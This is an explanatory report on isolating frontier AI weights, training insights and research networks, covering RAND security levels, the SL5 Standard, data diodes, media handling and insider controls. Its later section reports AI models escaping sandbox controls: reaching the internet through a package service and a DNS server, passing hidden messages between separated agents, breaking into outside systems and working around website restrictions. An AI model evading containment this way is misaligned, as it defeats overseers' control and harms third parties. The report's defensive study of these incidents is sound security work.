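| Training insight | A page of text or a conversation | Under a minute | A better way to build future models |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | A quarter of a second | Everything the key unlocks |

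A fine-tuning add-on is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged. For each large grid of weights, it trains two thin grids whose product is a correction to the original. Two thin grids of 10,000 by 16 hold 320,000 numbers in total, compared with 100 million in a full grid of 10,000 by 10,000. The developer chooses the 16, which is called the add-on's rank.

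*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, cut the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 GB to a 35 MB add-on. The add-ons for two smaller models in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) were 33.6 and 100.8 MB. Add-ons get larger at higher ranks, and in *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) the file grew from 48 MB at rank 16 to 770 MB at rank 256. An add-on for a frontier model could be larger still. The GPT-3 and chemistry add-ons were between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the size of the full model, and the same proportions for Kimi K3 at 16 bits would give about 0.6 to 5.6 GB.

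A LoRA adapter, an add-on to a model, may hold less information than its file size suggests. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) estimates that a 40-million-parameter adapter, which takes up 80 MB at 16 bits, can hold about 10 MB of incompressible data. That is still enough for thousands of pages of confidential text. The adapter does little without the original model, but a thief may already have that model if its weights are open or were stolen earlier.

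A stolen key would open any copy of the weights encrypted with it outside the isolated network, however large. The inventory should therefore list every such copy, its location and its key. RAND recommends that from SL4 the key be generated inside the protected part of the chip that uses it and never leave. At SL5, it also rules out any way to recover a lost key. Thieves then have no recovery system to attack, but a hardware failure can make a copy permanently unreadable, so a company would need several copies encrypted with different keys.

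Training insights are the hardest to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to cover them, using a workshop and interviews with security and AI experts. It defines insights as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and finds that the most valuable ones have no natural "size defense". Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

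A thief can use stolen weights at once, but needs computing power, data and engineers to apply a stolen algorithmic insight. A thief who has these can use the insight in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who steals a few years of such progress could save far more than the cost of training one model.

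### RAND's network recommendations

RAND's 2024 report introduces isolation gradually. At SL3, an isolated network is one of three ways for staff to work with the weights. With this option, engineers can run any code on machines with no outside connections, in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave. RAND would limit this access to 50 people.

At SL4, the weights must stay in a physically separate setup, which can be one server or a whole data centre. The setup may have network connections, but hardware limits the total data they can send out each year to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 percent. Every connection passes through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code.

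At SL5, one of the two kinds of storage a developer can choose is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects to be used for training and any research that needs direct access to the weights. Data rarely leaves the network, several people must approve each release, and the total released must stay below 50 GB a month. The data leaves on encrypted media, each able to hold at most 1% of the full weights.

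At the 50 GB monthly ceiling, someone could remove all of Kimi K3's weights in about 31 months, compared with 20 years under SL4's 5 percent limit. One month's allowance would hold 500 add-ons of 100 MB each. SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, so the 5 percent limit still covers any continuous link, but for data that people carry out, most of the protection comes from the reviewers.

The alternative is a sealed device that holds the weights and does all the computing itself. It would support inference and limited fine-tuning and have no function for outputting the weights. RAND expected developers to use such devices to serve the public but knew of no working example. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes a "secure weight module" of this kind as a proposal.

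### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) turns these recommendations into a more detailed design. It is a preliminary draft by members of the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

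Thiergart and colleagues intend their network mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to get more of its models' value from internal research than from customers. The public cannot reach any part of the network, so the company would have to serve customers some other way.

The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is for research and engineering and has no connection to outside networks. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which are for work that reads the protected weights directly (training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability). Each enclave must fit within one facility, and hardware restricts how much data can leave the enclave.

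Enclave machines run only signed code. Staff test each program and attach a cryptographic signature, and the AI chips refuse to run anything without a valid one. Experiments that AI models design and run take place outside the enclaves. One version of the process would work like this:

1. A protected model inside an enclave writes a plan for an experiment.
2. The plan, which is only a small amount of text, goes out to the wider network.
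3. A less capable model there writes the code and runs it on a confined machine with few privileges.
4. If the result is worth applying to the protected model, staff test and sign the new code before it enters the enclave.

AI agents can therefore try thousands of ideas without running unreviewed code next to the weights. This arrangement hinders research that can't use a substitute model. Interpretability researchers often work by changing a line of code, looking at the result and changing it again, but the draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves. RAND's isolated room allows it. The stricter rule makes sense for an enclave with a live link to a larger network, because malicious code could use that link. A company could keep a small RAND-style room for interpretability, with its own copy of the weights and no link at all, although this would depart from the draft and give guards another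 copy to protect.

### Whether a network across several cities is air-gapped

Thiergart and colleagues call the SL5 Network air-gapped, but it may join data centres and offices in different cities over encrypted links. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

Under Shirey's definition, whether linked sites count as air-gapped depends on the cable between them. Sites joined by a fibre that carries only their traffic form one large network with no physical connection to any other. If their traffic passes through a telecoms company's equipment, they are connected to an outside network, and only encryption separates their traffic from it.

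The difference matters less in practice. Nobody can guard hundreds of kilometres of fibre, so a capable state could probably tap a dedicated line too. The encryption devices are then the boundary, and an attacker who broke into both would have the kind of remote route that an air gap is supposed to remove. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand such an attacker. The design is safer to treat as a very well-protected private network than as an air gap.

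They also describe the enclaves as air-gapped, although each has a limited link to the SL5 Network for incoming code and outgoing answers. The enclaves are better protected than the rest because no network may directly join two of them. Anything too large for the outbound limit travels between them on encrypted drives, which could make training across several sites impractical. Anyone with a copy of a drive and its stolen key could read the data. The draft requires two people to authorise operations on the weights and suggests splitting keys so that neither person holds a whole one. Using a new key for each shipment and destroying it on arrival would also prevent a thief who had copied a drive from decrypting it by getting into the key store later.

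The research code and training insights are in the wider network, so they can travel over the long-distance links. If the security of those links fails, a thief gets the code and insights before the weights. A company with a few especially valuable insights should keep them at one site, as it does with the weights.

### Isolating the weights or all research

Isolating only the weights affects the fewest people. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number of people with authorised access cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Everyone else could keep their laptops, internet access and outside software, but the company's insights would then have only ordinary corporate security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

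Isolating all research would change how the whole company works. At level 4 for insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for air-gapped production networks, a ban on AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere, strict rules on international travel, and remote work only from approved fixed locations. At level 5, the most sensitive insights stay in completely isolated facilities. Remote work on insights ends, and the company may need living quarters on site. Nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments (groups of people and systems cleared for one set of secrets). The experts broadly agreed that such measures were costly and that strong security might require them, but disagreed on whether any particular company's insights justified them.

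The SL5 Standard would also be hard to staff. Every place with access to the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area that only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter unescorted. Thiergart and colleagues say that level is for custodians of the weights. Under a literal reading of the draft, a researcher one level below would need an escort even at their own desk. A company with hundreds of researchers would have to vet nearly all of them as custodians or relax the rule. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting is good enough for this threat without government help.

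Isolation also protects insights less well than it protects weights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most worried about human intelligence, in which spies recruit, blackmail or simply chat with employees. An air gap does not stop a researcher from explaining an idea in conversation. It gives more protection to know-how too complicated to remember, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Some insights are worth protecting only briefly, because a rival will discover them independently within weeks.

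For most companies, it seems best to keep the weights, their keys, the add-ons for protected models and the full training code inside the isolated network. Early ideas and experiments on small models can stay outside, with access limited to the teams that need them. The case for isolating all research may grow stronger as AI models do more of it, because fewer people would need to know each insight and isolation would disrupt fewer people's work. The SL5 Standard seems to be designed for that situation.

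The buildings would be expensive under either approach. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres would take "tens of billions in funding" and proposes starting with small pilots that run models but don't train them. The pilots could also house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered how dangerous it was only after training it.

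### Shielding

Thiergart and colleagues base their Red Zones on the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with radio shielding, and power-conditioning equipment keeps outsiders from reading signals from the wiring. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and allows windows only where safety codes require them. In the enclaves, machines that process the protected weights also go in shielded racks, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. Whether the racks need that much shielding is still an open question.

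Such shielding should stop radio channels like TrojPix and RAMBO from reaching a receiver outside. It may do less against magnetic signals like MagWhisper's, but their range is so short that searching people and equipment at the door is a better defence.

### Missing hardware and the 2028/2029 horizon

The SL5 Standard depends on AI chips that companies can't yet buy. An ordinary processor, called the host, normally controls an AI chip. The host also runs the operating system and is easier to attack. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to protect itself by keeping its memory closed to the host, checking its own code, encrypting its traffic with other chips and resisting physical tampering. They report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host for memory isolation and code checks, and that commercial security designs don't try to stop physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* similarly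 finds that current protections of this type were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

Even if all code is signed, a compromised host could leak the weights by running approved operations in an unapproved order. For example, it could combine an operation that copies a block of memory with one that sends out a result. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. The chip's firmware could check the order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, developers could merge many operations into a few large programs that staff can verify as a whole. This avoids waiting for chip manufacturers but makes the software harder to write. It is unclear whether either method will work for training or interpretability.

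The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants a company to be able to reach it within six months of deciding to. Six months is realistic only if the shielded buildings, vetted staff and suitable chips already exist. Manufacturers have to include the security features before they finalise a chip's design, so customers need to ask for them years ahead. The target date may also be too late. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

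## Moving data and equipment across the boundary

An isolated AI cluster needs a steady supply of software, data and hardware, and some items, such as broken drives, also have to leave it. Bachicha, who leads work on such transfers at Sandia, gives two main ways to move data between networks at different security levels: a one-way data diode, or "Sneakernet", in which a person carries the media. Neither method detects malicious files, so most of the protection comes from what staff do to the files before the transfer.

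### Checking files before they cross

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) requires everything from outside to go first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal network. Data must stay there until it passes screening, and anything that fails goes into quarantine. Because the staging machines face the internet, a company should expect intruders on them, rebuild them often from a clean copy, and keep no signing keys there.

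The next step is scanning. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which writes security rules for Australian government systems, tells staff to scan manual imports for malicious code and for active content, such as a macro that runs when someone opens a document. Scanners mostly recognise known attacks. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a vendor's brochure, points out that they also need frequent updates, which is awkward behind an air gap. Scanners in the staging area can update online, though. Thiergart and colleagues also want a record of which scanner version checked each file, so that staff can recheck old deliveries when the scanner improves.

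Conversion can remove attacks that no scanner recognises. Software rewrites each file in a simpler format with less room to hide code, such as plain text for a document or a grid of pixel values for an image. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a version based on advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Software converts the file, and then a separate chip with circuits configured for this one task checks the result. The converter has to read complicated and possibly hostile files, so an attacker may take it over. The chip only has to confirm that the output fits a simple format, which gives an attacker much less to exploit.

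The NCSC is retiring its original import pattern, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The replacement treats a transfer as a pipeline of functions that each add some confidence in the data. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) cautions against relying on a single appliance between two networks, and assumes that attackers can find or buy unknown flaws and chain them together.

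People then review whatever the software could not classify. Thiergart and colleagues say a company can review either all the quarantined data or a sample large enough to show whether the detection works.

Finally, authorised staff sign the approved files. The signing software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Machines inside the network check the signature before they install anything. This check detects tampering after approval, but not flaws that the reviewers missed.

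### How a data diode works

Most file transfers use a protocol called TCP, in which the receiver acknowledges each piece of data and the sender repeats anything that goes unacknowledged. TCP can't even open a connection without a reply, and a diode lets no reply through. Diode products therefore put a proxy, a computer that stands in for the missing partner, on each side:

1. The sending proxy accepts the file over an ordinary connection and supplies the acknowledgements itself.
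2. It discards the network headers, splits the contents into numbered blocks, adds redundant data and transmits the blocks through the diode.
3. The receiving proxy repairs damaged blocks where it can, reassembles the file and checks its hash.
4. It opens a new connection to the file's destination.

Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* notes that the protocol break in a data diode also blocks attacks hidden in packet headers, because only the packets' contents cross. Owl sells diodes, but the claim follows from the design. The sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived, so operators can send everything twice or have someone inside bring out a list of the missing blocks.

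A diode does not block malicious content. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written for industrial plants, describes diodes as valuable because a wrong setting cannot restore two-way traffic, but says they guarantee only the direction of flow. If a diode delivers untrusted files straight to software on the trusted side, an attacker can exploit a flaw in that software. At a minimum, the NCSC expects hardware to verify the structure of the files before they reach that software.

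The guidance also warns against using a pair of diodes, one in each direction, with software on the trusted side that processes untrusted content and joins the two flows. This restores a two-way connection, and an attacker who takes over the software can send commands in and get data out. An AI company might be tempted to build such a system to take in questions and send out answers.

Companies should buy equipment for connecting networks at different security levels, if they can, rather than develop it. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department presentation (Adam, 2024), estimated that developing a new system takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. A company that started in December 2026 would finish in late 2028 at the earliest, close to the SL5 Task Force's target date. The system also needs patches for as long as it runs, and Adam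 lists insiders and compromised suppliers among the threats to it.

### Controlled media and transfer stations

Some deliveries will still arrive by hand. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) advises organisations to buy their own media, label each item with who may use it and on which network, and treat every other device as untrusted. Staff should scan media before and after use, write-protect them when a machine will only read from them, and reformat them before use in a different environment.

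The NSA's own rule is stricter, requiring a scan at each use and limiting a magnetic or solid-state device to a single data transfer (NSA, 2019). That limit would have defeated malware like USBStealer, which needed the same drive to travel back and forth.

A transfer station reads incoming media for all the machines inside the air gap, so it's an obvious target. It should be unable to sign files, and the internal machines should check signatures themselves. An intruder who controlled the station could then block or delay a delivery but could not alter one unnoticed. Write-once discs suit small outbound transfers because their low capacity makes stealing weights harder. A thief would need 332 ordinary DVDs, at 4.7 GB each, to remove the weights of Kimi K3.

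### Software, chips and training data

Conversion doesn't work for software, which has to remain executable. Staff can read the changes to open-source packages and compile the programs themselves, but firmware usually arrives only as compiled code. The SL5 draft requires AI accelerators (the chips that train and run the models) to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature. An attacker who has stolen the signing key can still get code in. The company should at least check that its copy has the same hash as the one other customers received, which makes it harder to slip a special version to one target.

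Thiergart and colleagues call for testing a sample of the accelerators before accepting them. The tests check whether the chip blocks the host from accessing its memory, proves its identity correctly and rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling works well for finding design faults, which every chip shares, but poorly for finding a few chips that someone has altered. If an attacker has tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. To reach 95 percent, the company would have to test about 2,600 chips, and the tests would have to recognise the tampering. Physical inspection, including X-rays, has the same sampling problem.

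Training data is the hardest incoming material to check. Converting it to plain text protects the computers that read it but not the model trained on it, because the attack can be in the meaning of the words. The SL5 draft requires all external data to be screened for poisoning (examples that teach a model a hidden fault), jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) and inputs designed to cause errors. This screening covers text, images, audio, video and code, including code written to mislead AI models that review code.

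Thiergart and colleagues say that reliable detection is an open research problem and that the best current defenses are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They still require the staging area, along with investment in better detection. Screening is therefore a precaution that can't be relied on to block the attackers SL5 is supposed to stop.

Human reviewers can't read enough of the data to make up the difference. One person can read a megabyte a day, so 10 TB of text would take 10 million working days. If the detector flags one part in 1,000, reviewers would still have 10 GB to read, which would take one person 10,000 days. Five people could finish in a month only if the detector flagged about one part in 100,000. An attacker could also overwhelm them with harmless data designed to set off the detector. A company should therefore record where each batch came from, so that it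 can remove a bad source and retrain. It should also test the finished model on the assumption that some poison got through.

### A monthly software update

A monthly update might contain 200 GB of operating-system patches, drivers, firmware and software libraries. The times below are illustrative estimates for a well-staffed company.

| Step | Work | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Fetch the files and check the publishers' signatures | 0.5 |
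| Scanning | Run two scanners and deal with quarantined files | 1 |
| Conversion | Compile open-source packages, turn documents into plain text | 1 |
| Human review | Five people read 30,000 changed lines of code | 2.5 |
| Testing | Run the update on a small copy of the cluster | 5 |
| Signing | Two people approve the tested files | 0.5 |
| Transfer | Send the files through a diode twice and compare hashes | 0.5 |
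| Installation | Update a few machines, then the rest | 3 |
| Total | | 14 |

The review estimate assumes that each reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, and that the company reads only the changes to software that runs near the weights. Moving 200 GB across the boundary takes only 27 minutes on a one-gigabit link. A careful company with an ordinary network would also review, test and install in stages, so the boundary accounts for about three of the 14 days.

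A patch that just misses the monthly collection would wait about seven weeks in all. Isolation makes the delay less dangerous, because a remote attacker can't reach the unpatched machines, but malware brought in with a delivery could still use the flaw. The company could get an urgent patch through in about three days by testing it for one day and reading only the lines it changes. It should reserve this route for flaws that its own staff have confirmed, because an attacker could exploit the urgency to get a malicious update installed.

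### Storage density and hand-carried theft

An egress cap limits only the data that crosses a network link, so it doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Drives now hold a lot of data for their size. SanDisk sells a 2 TB microSD card the size of a fingernail, and Solidigm makes a 122.88 TB data-centre drive that would fit in a coat pocket.

| Item | Capacity | Approximate size | Full copies of Kimi K3 |
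|---|---|---|---|
| microSD card | 2 TB | 15 × 11 × 1 mm | 1 |
| M.2 solid-state drive, as used in laptops | 8 TB | 80 × 22 mm | 5 |
| LTO-9 backup tape | 18 TB | 10 × 10 × 2 cm | 11 |
| 2.5-inch data-centre drive | 122.88 TB | 10 × 7 × 1.5 cm | 78 |

Under RAND's limit of 50 GB a month, a thief with no other way to get the data out would need 31 months to steal what one microSD card can carry out of the building in an afternoon. The M.2 drive could hold all of Kimi K3's parameters even at 16 bits each, or about 5.6 TB.

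### Broken drives, returned hardware, backups and logs

Drives fail all the time in large clusters, and manufacturers often want them back under warranty. A drive that no longer responds to commands can still hold readable data that staff can't overwrite, so the company should give up the refund and destroy the drive on site.

Other parts can retain data too. NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) counts memory chips, smart cards and configurable chips as solid-state storage, and one of its approved methods is to grind them into particles about 2 millimetres across. NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2026) has separate procedures for magnetic, heat-assisted magnetic, optical and solid-state devices. A faulty accelerator may lose the data in its main memory when it loses power, but its board also contains flash chips, which retain data without power, so it should not go back to the vendor intact.

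Grinding a drive can leave a lot of data on each fragment. A 2 TB microSD card holds an average of nearly 50 GB per 2-millimetre square. Reading a broken chip would be extremely difficult, and if the drive has encrypted everything since its first use, destroying the key makes any recovered data unreadable. NIST (2025) describes this method, called cryptographic erase, as common across all encrypted media. It fails if someone kept a copy of the key or if the drive's encryption was faulty, so a company should both erase the key and grind the drive if it held weights.

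An insider can also get around the destruction step by feeding a blank drive to the grinder and keeping the real one. Two people should check the drive's serial number against the inventory when it leaves its slot and again at the grinder, and keep the drive in a sealed container in between.

A backup is a complete copy, so moving one to another site for safekeeping means carrying the whole model across the boundary with official approval. The encrypted tape and its key should travel separately, so that a thief has to intercept both.

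Logs can contain almost anything. When a program crashes, the system may save the contents of its memory to help engineers find the fault. A full dump from an accelerator with 192 GB of memory could hold about 12 percent of Kimi K3. Staff should analyse these files inside the network and send vendors only short text logs with fixed fields. The NCSC recommends checking data against a list of permitted structures and values, and decoding any encoded field to check its contents. For security monitoring, it suggests a diode that feeds logs into a separate isolated network. If that network is in the same guarded building, the logs don't need to leave the building.

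### Controls on people and how they fail

The cheapest control is to block access to ports where a thief could plug in a card. NIST suggests port locks, epoxy or locked cabinets, as well as alerts when someone connects a device. An administrator can silence an alert or re-enable a port disabled in software, but can't easily remove epoxy without being noticed. Blocking ports doesn't prevent someone from removing a server's own drive.

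Encryption at rest keeps stored data unreadable without a key, so it protects the data on a drive that someone removes. It does not protect the weights from someone who controls the machine while it is using them, because the machine already has the key.

Exit searches have to find memory cards that weigh less than a gram and contain very little metal. A walk-through metal detector would probably miss one. Guards can use handheld semiconductor detectors, but these work only at close range and are set off by all legitimate electronics. The SL5 draft requires interlocking double doors at every entrance to and exit from a Red Zone, which gives guards time to search. Outgoing equipment needs to be searched as carefully as people, since a card easily fits inside a dead power supply. Searches can't find what someone has memorised, and for that the draft relies on post-employment restrictions on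 the weights' custodians.

The two-person rule addresses the insider more directly. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. The rule fails if the second person is bored, trusts a longtime colleague or can't follow what the first is typing. It also fails if both are working for the thief. In a discussion of the rule that the draft reproduces, NIST suggests rotating the duties to reduce collusion.

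Rotation has a drawback, though, if an intelligence agency recruits more than one custodian. Suppose it has recruited two of 50. If the company assigns fixed pairs, the two have a 2 percent chance of being partners. If it redraws the pairs every day, the chance is 2 percent each day, and over 250 working days the two are about 99 percent likely to share at least one shift. Fixed pairs are therefore better against two people recruited separately, although rotation is better against a single insider trying to win over a partner. A company could keep the rotation and require a third person, from a different team and chosen at the last minute, for anything that involves copying the weights or removing a drive that has held them.

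## Training and research without an outside connection

Scheduled deliveries work for monthly software updates, but researchers and AI agents often discover halfway through a task that they need another package or web page. An isolated network therefore has to store most of what they will need in advance.

### What researchers and agents fetch from the internet

| Use of the internet | Substitute inside the network | What the substitute lacks |
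|---|---|---|
| Installing software packages | Mirror of the public registries | Releases since the last delivery |
| Searching and reading the web | Stored, indexed copy | New pages, and pages nobody saved |
| Practising on websites | Working copies of typical sites | The variety of real sites |
| Calling outside services | A model that imitates the replies | Accuracy |
| AI coding assistants | The company's own model | Other companies' tools |
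| Metrics, logs and logins | The same services, run in-house | Little, but staff have to run them |

Most AI software depends on third-party packages, which programmers download from public registries. A company can replace a public registry with a proxy or a mirror. A proxy downloads a package the first time someone requests it and keeps a copy. A mirror holds the whole registry, or a large selection of it, and staff update it through the inbound checks. Only a mirror suits an isolated network, because a proxy keeps a live connection to the outside and uses it to answer requests from inside.

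During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They wrote files to Artifactory, a package service, and used it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). They also reached the internet through Artifactory and broke into systems at Hugging Face. A read-only mirror with no outside connection would probably have blocked both the messaging and the internet access.

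For web browsing, OpenAI saves and indexes a large number of real pages, and its models search and read the saved copies. *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes this arrangement. All of OpenAI's frontier models now do their reinforcement learning this way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Saved pages also make experiments easier to repeat because they don't change between runs.

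A task whose answer is missing from the copy wastes computing time and can be dangerous. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), warns that agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it, which makes them more likely to go beyond their limits. It asks the organisations that test its models for hacking ability to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable. A company should also check that the search tasks it sets inside an isolated network are solvable.

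A saved page can't take an order or accept a form, but WebArena, an independent research project, provides working copies of a shop, a forum, a content-management system and a software-development site, along with a map and a wiki. Researchers can run all of them on their own machines. According to 虎嗅网, WebArena checks the outcome of a task. If the model had to create a code repository, for example, WebArena checks whether that repository exists on the site.

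A language model can also imitate the outside world. Anthropic did this to test a model it had deliberately trained to cheat. A second model made up the result of every command, so the first model's attacks on outside companies never reached anything real. This method can cover services that nobody has time to copy, but a model trained on inaccurate replies may learn habits that fail on the real service.

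Simulations can also make an accidental internet connection more dangerous. In three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems because another company had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks they may have explained away signs that the systems were real. It now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

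An isolated network has no good substitute for current information. A researcher can read the news on a separate, connected computer, but staff would have to carry in whatever an isolated agent needs. Real websites also change their layout, block automated visitors and fail at random, and a model that has practised only on copies may first encounter these problems when customers use it. Some evaluations also need the real internet. For these, Anthropic works out with the outside tester whether they can reliably stop a run if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

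Other companies' AI tools are a growing problem, because coding assistants usually send the programmer's code to their makers' servers. A model can run inside an air-gapped network, as o3 did at Los Alamos, so an AI company can use its own there. It could use another company's product only if the vendor were willing to install a version inside the network.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have cut off

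OpenAI has removed live web access from all training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) traces the change to an incident on 20 September, when a model got online through a misconfigured DNS server. DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses, usually pass on queries they can't answer, so a query for an invented name can carry a message out and the reply can carry one back. While working on a search task, the model used the server to put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

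The company explained its new rules in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) and *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The rules put three layers between a model and the internet. A sandbox limits what the model's programs can access, a virtual machine separates those programs from the underlying server, and a network boundary blocks internet access for the whole cluster.

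Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites.

Both companies took these steps to contain their own models, not to stop spies. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gave three reasons for controlling research more tightly than public use. Models in research have not finished their safety training and review. Research can involve unusually large groups of agents, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, models take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

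OpenAI had already proposed offline operation as a defence against theft, and The Decoder lists it among six measures the company suggested for protecting weights. OpenAI took all frontier training offline only after its models had escaped. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security programme with both theft and escape in mind. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

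Neither company has a full air gap. OpenAI still needs outside connections to collect metrics, keep logs and check identities, although it could in principle run those services itself. Its models also leave the isolated environment before release, when staff start using them for real work. At that stage the models can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Anthropic's October cut covers only internal evaluations.

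Containing a model and protecting its weights also require barriers in different places. A sandbox surrounds the programs that a model runs, while the weights are usually on other machines. In the set-up that Anthropic recommends for hacking tests, the sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's interface. A spy who broke into the machines behind that interface, or bribed an engineer who runs them, would not have to get through the sandbox. OpenAI's network boundary and Anthropic's default block on outbound traffic are more useful against theft because they cover whole clusters, but neither stops someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

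### Training at more than one site

A developer may want to train a model at several sites because no single site has enough power or chips. In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the weights and processes different data. At every step, each site calculates a gradient, a list of numbers indicating how to change each weight to reduce the error. The sites average their gradients and make the same changes to every copy.

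The gradient is therefore about as large as the model, or 5.6 TB for a model the size of Kimi K3 at 16 bits per number. If each step took 30 seconds, each site would have to send about 1.5 terabits per second. RAND's example of an SL4 limit is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, which would allow 280 GB, so a single exchange would use up 20 years' allowance. Raising the cap would defeat its purpose, because a link that can carry the gradients can carry the weights just as fast, and encrypted traffic looks the same in both cases. The gradients are also sensitive, because a thief who had an early checkpoint and every later change could reconstruct the finished model.

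The SL5 Standard requires large transfers between enclaves to go by encrypted drive, but it does not settle how to train models under that rule. In *Open Questions*, the task force asks for creative ways to do so and does not set a figure for the outbound limit. In *Security Architecture Overview*, it gives one example, which it calls speculative, of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

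If two sites trained a model of Kimi K3's size with a daily exchange, each would send the other 5.6 TB a day. Each load would fit on one laptop drive. A 60-day run would take 120 deliveries and move 672 TB.

Transporting the drives would take longer than copying the data. At a gigabyte per second, writing 5.6 TB takes about 93 minutes, and reading it at the other end takes just as long. With six hours on the road, the exchange takes about nine hours. If both sites waited for it, they would lose 38 percent of their computing time. They could keep training in the meantime, but the changes they received would then apply to an out-of-date version of the model.

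Moving 5.6 TB a day takes an average of about 520 megabits per second, which an ordinary office line could carry. Couriers are safer than such a line only if people check and guard every drive, and they have 120 chances to make a mistake during a 60-day run.

It is also unclear how well the model would learn. Each site would take well over a thousand steps between exchanges instead of one, so the two copies of the model would drift apart. The sites would also have to exchange their accumulated changes instead of a single gradient. Reinforcement learning is probably best suited to this kind of training, because much of its computing goes into generating and scoring attempts, which each site can do alone.

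A company could probably shrink the exchange to a few gigabytes a day by training only a fine-tuning add-on, but this might not teach the model as much new skill as training the full weights. Until someone tests these methods on a frontier model, the safest plan is to fit each training run into one facility.

### The productivity dispute

The main objection to isolation is that a company would lose its lead. Thiergart, who supports SL5, warned in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation of US government secret programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to an industry that has to keep a competitive pace, and said it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to data centres in the desert. Compartmentalisation divides staff into groups that can't share information, but a company could isolate its network and still let everyone inside talk freely, which would avoid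 much of the lost productivity.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* partly supports the objection. It recommends SL5 facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them less suitable for general use. Fixed software would make most AI research impossible, so a research network would have to be more flexible than these facilities.

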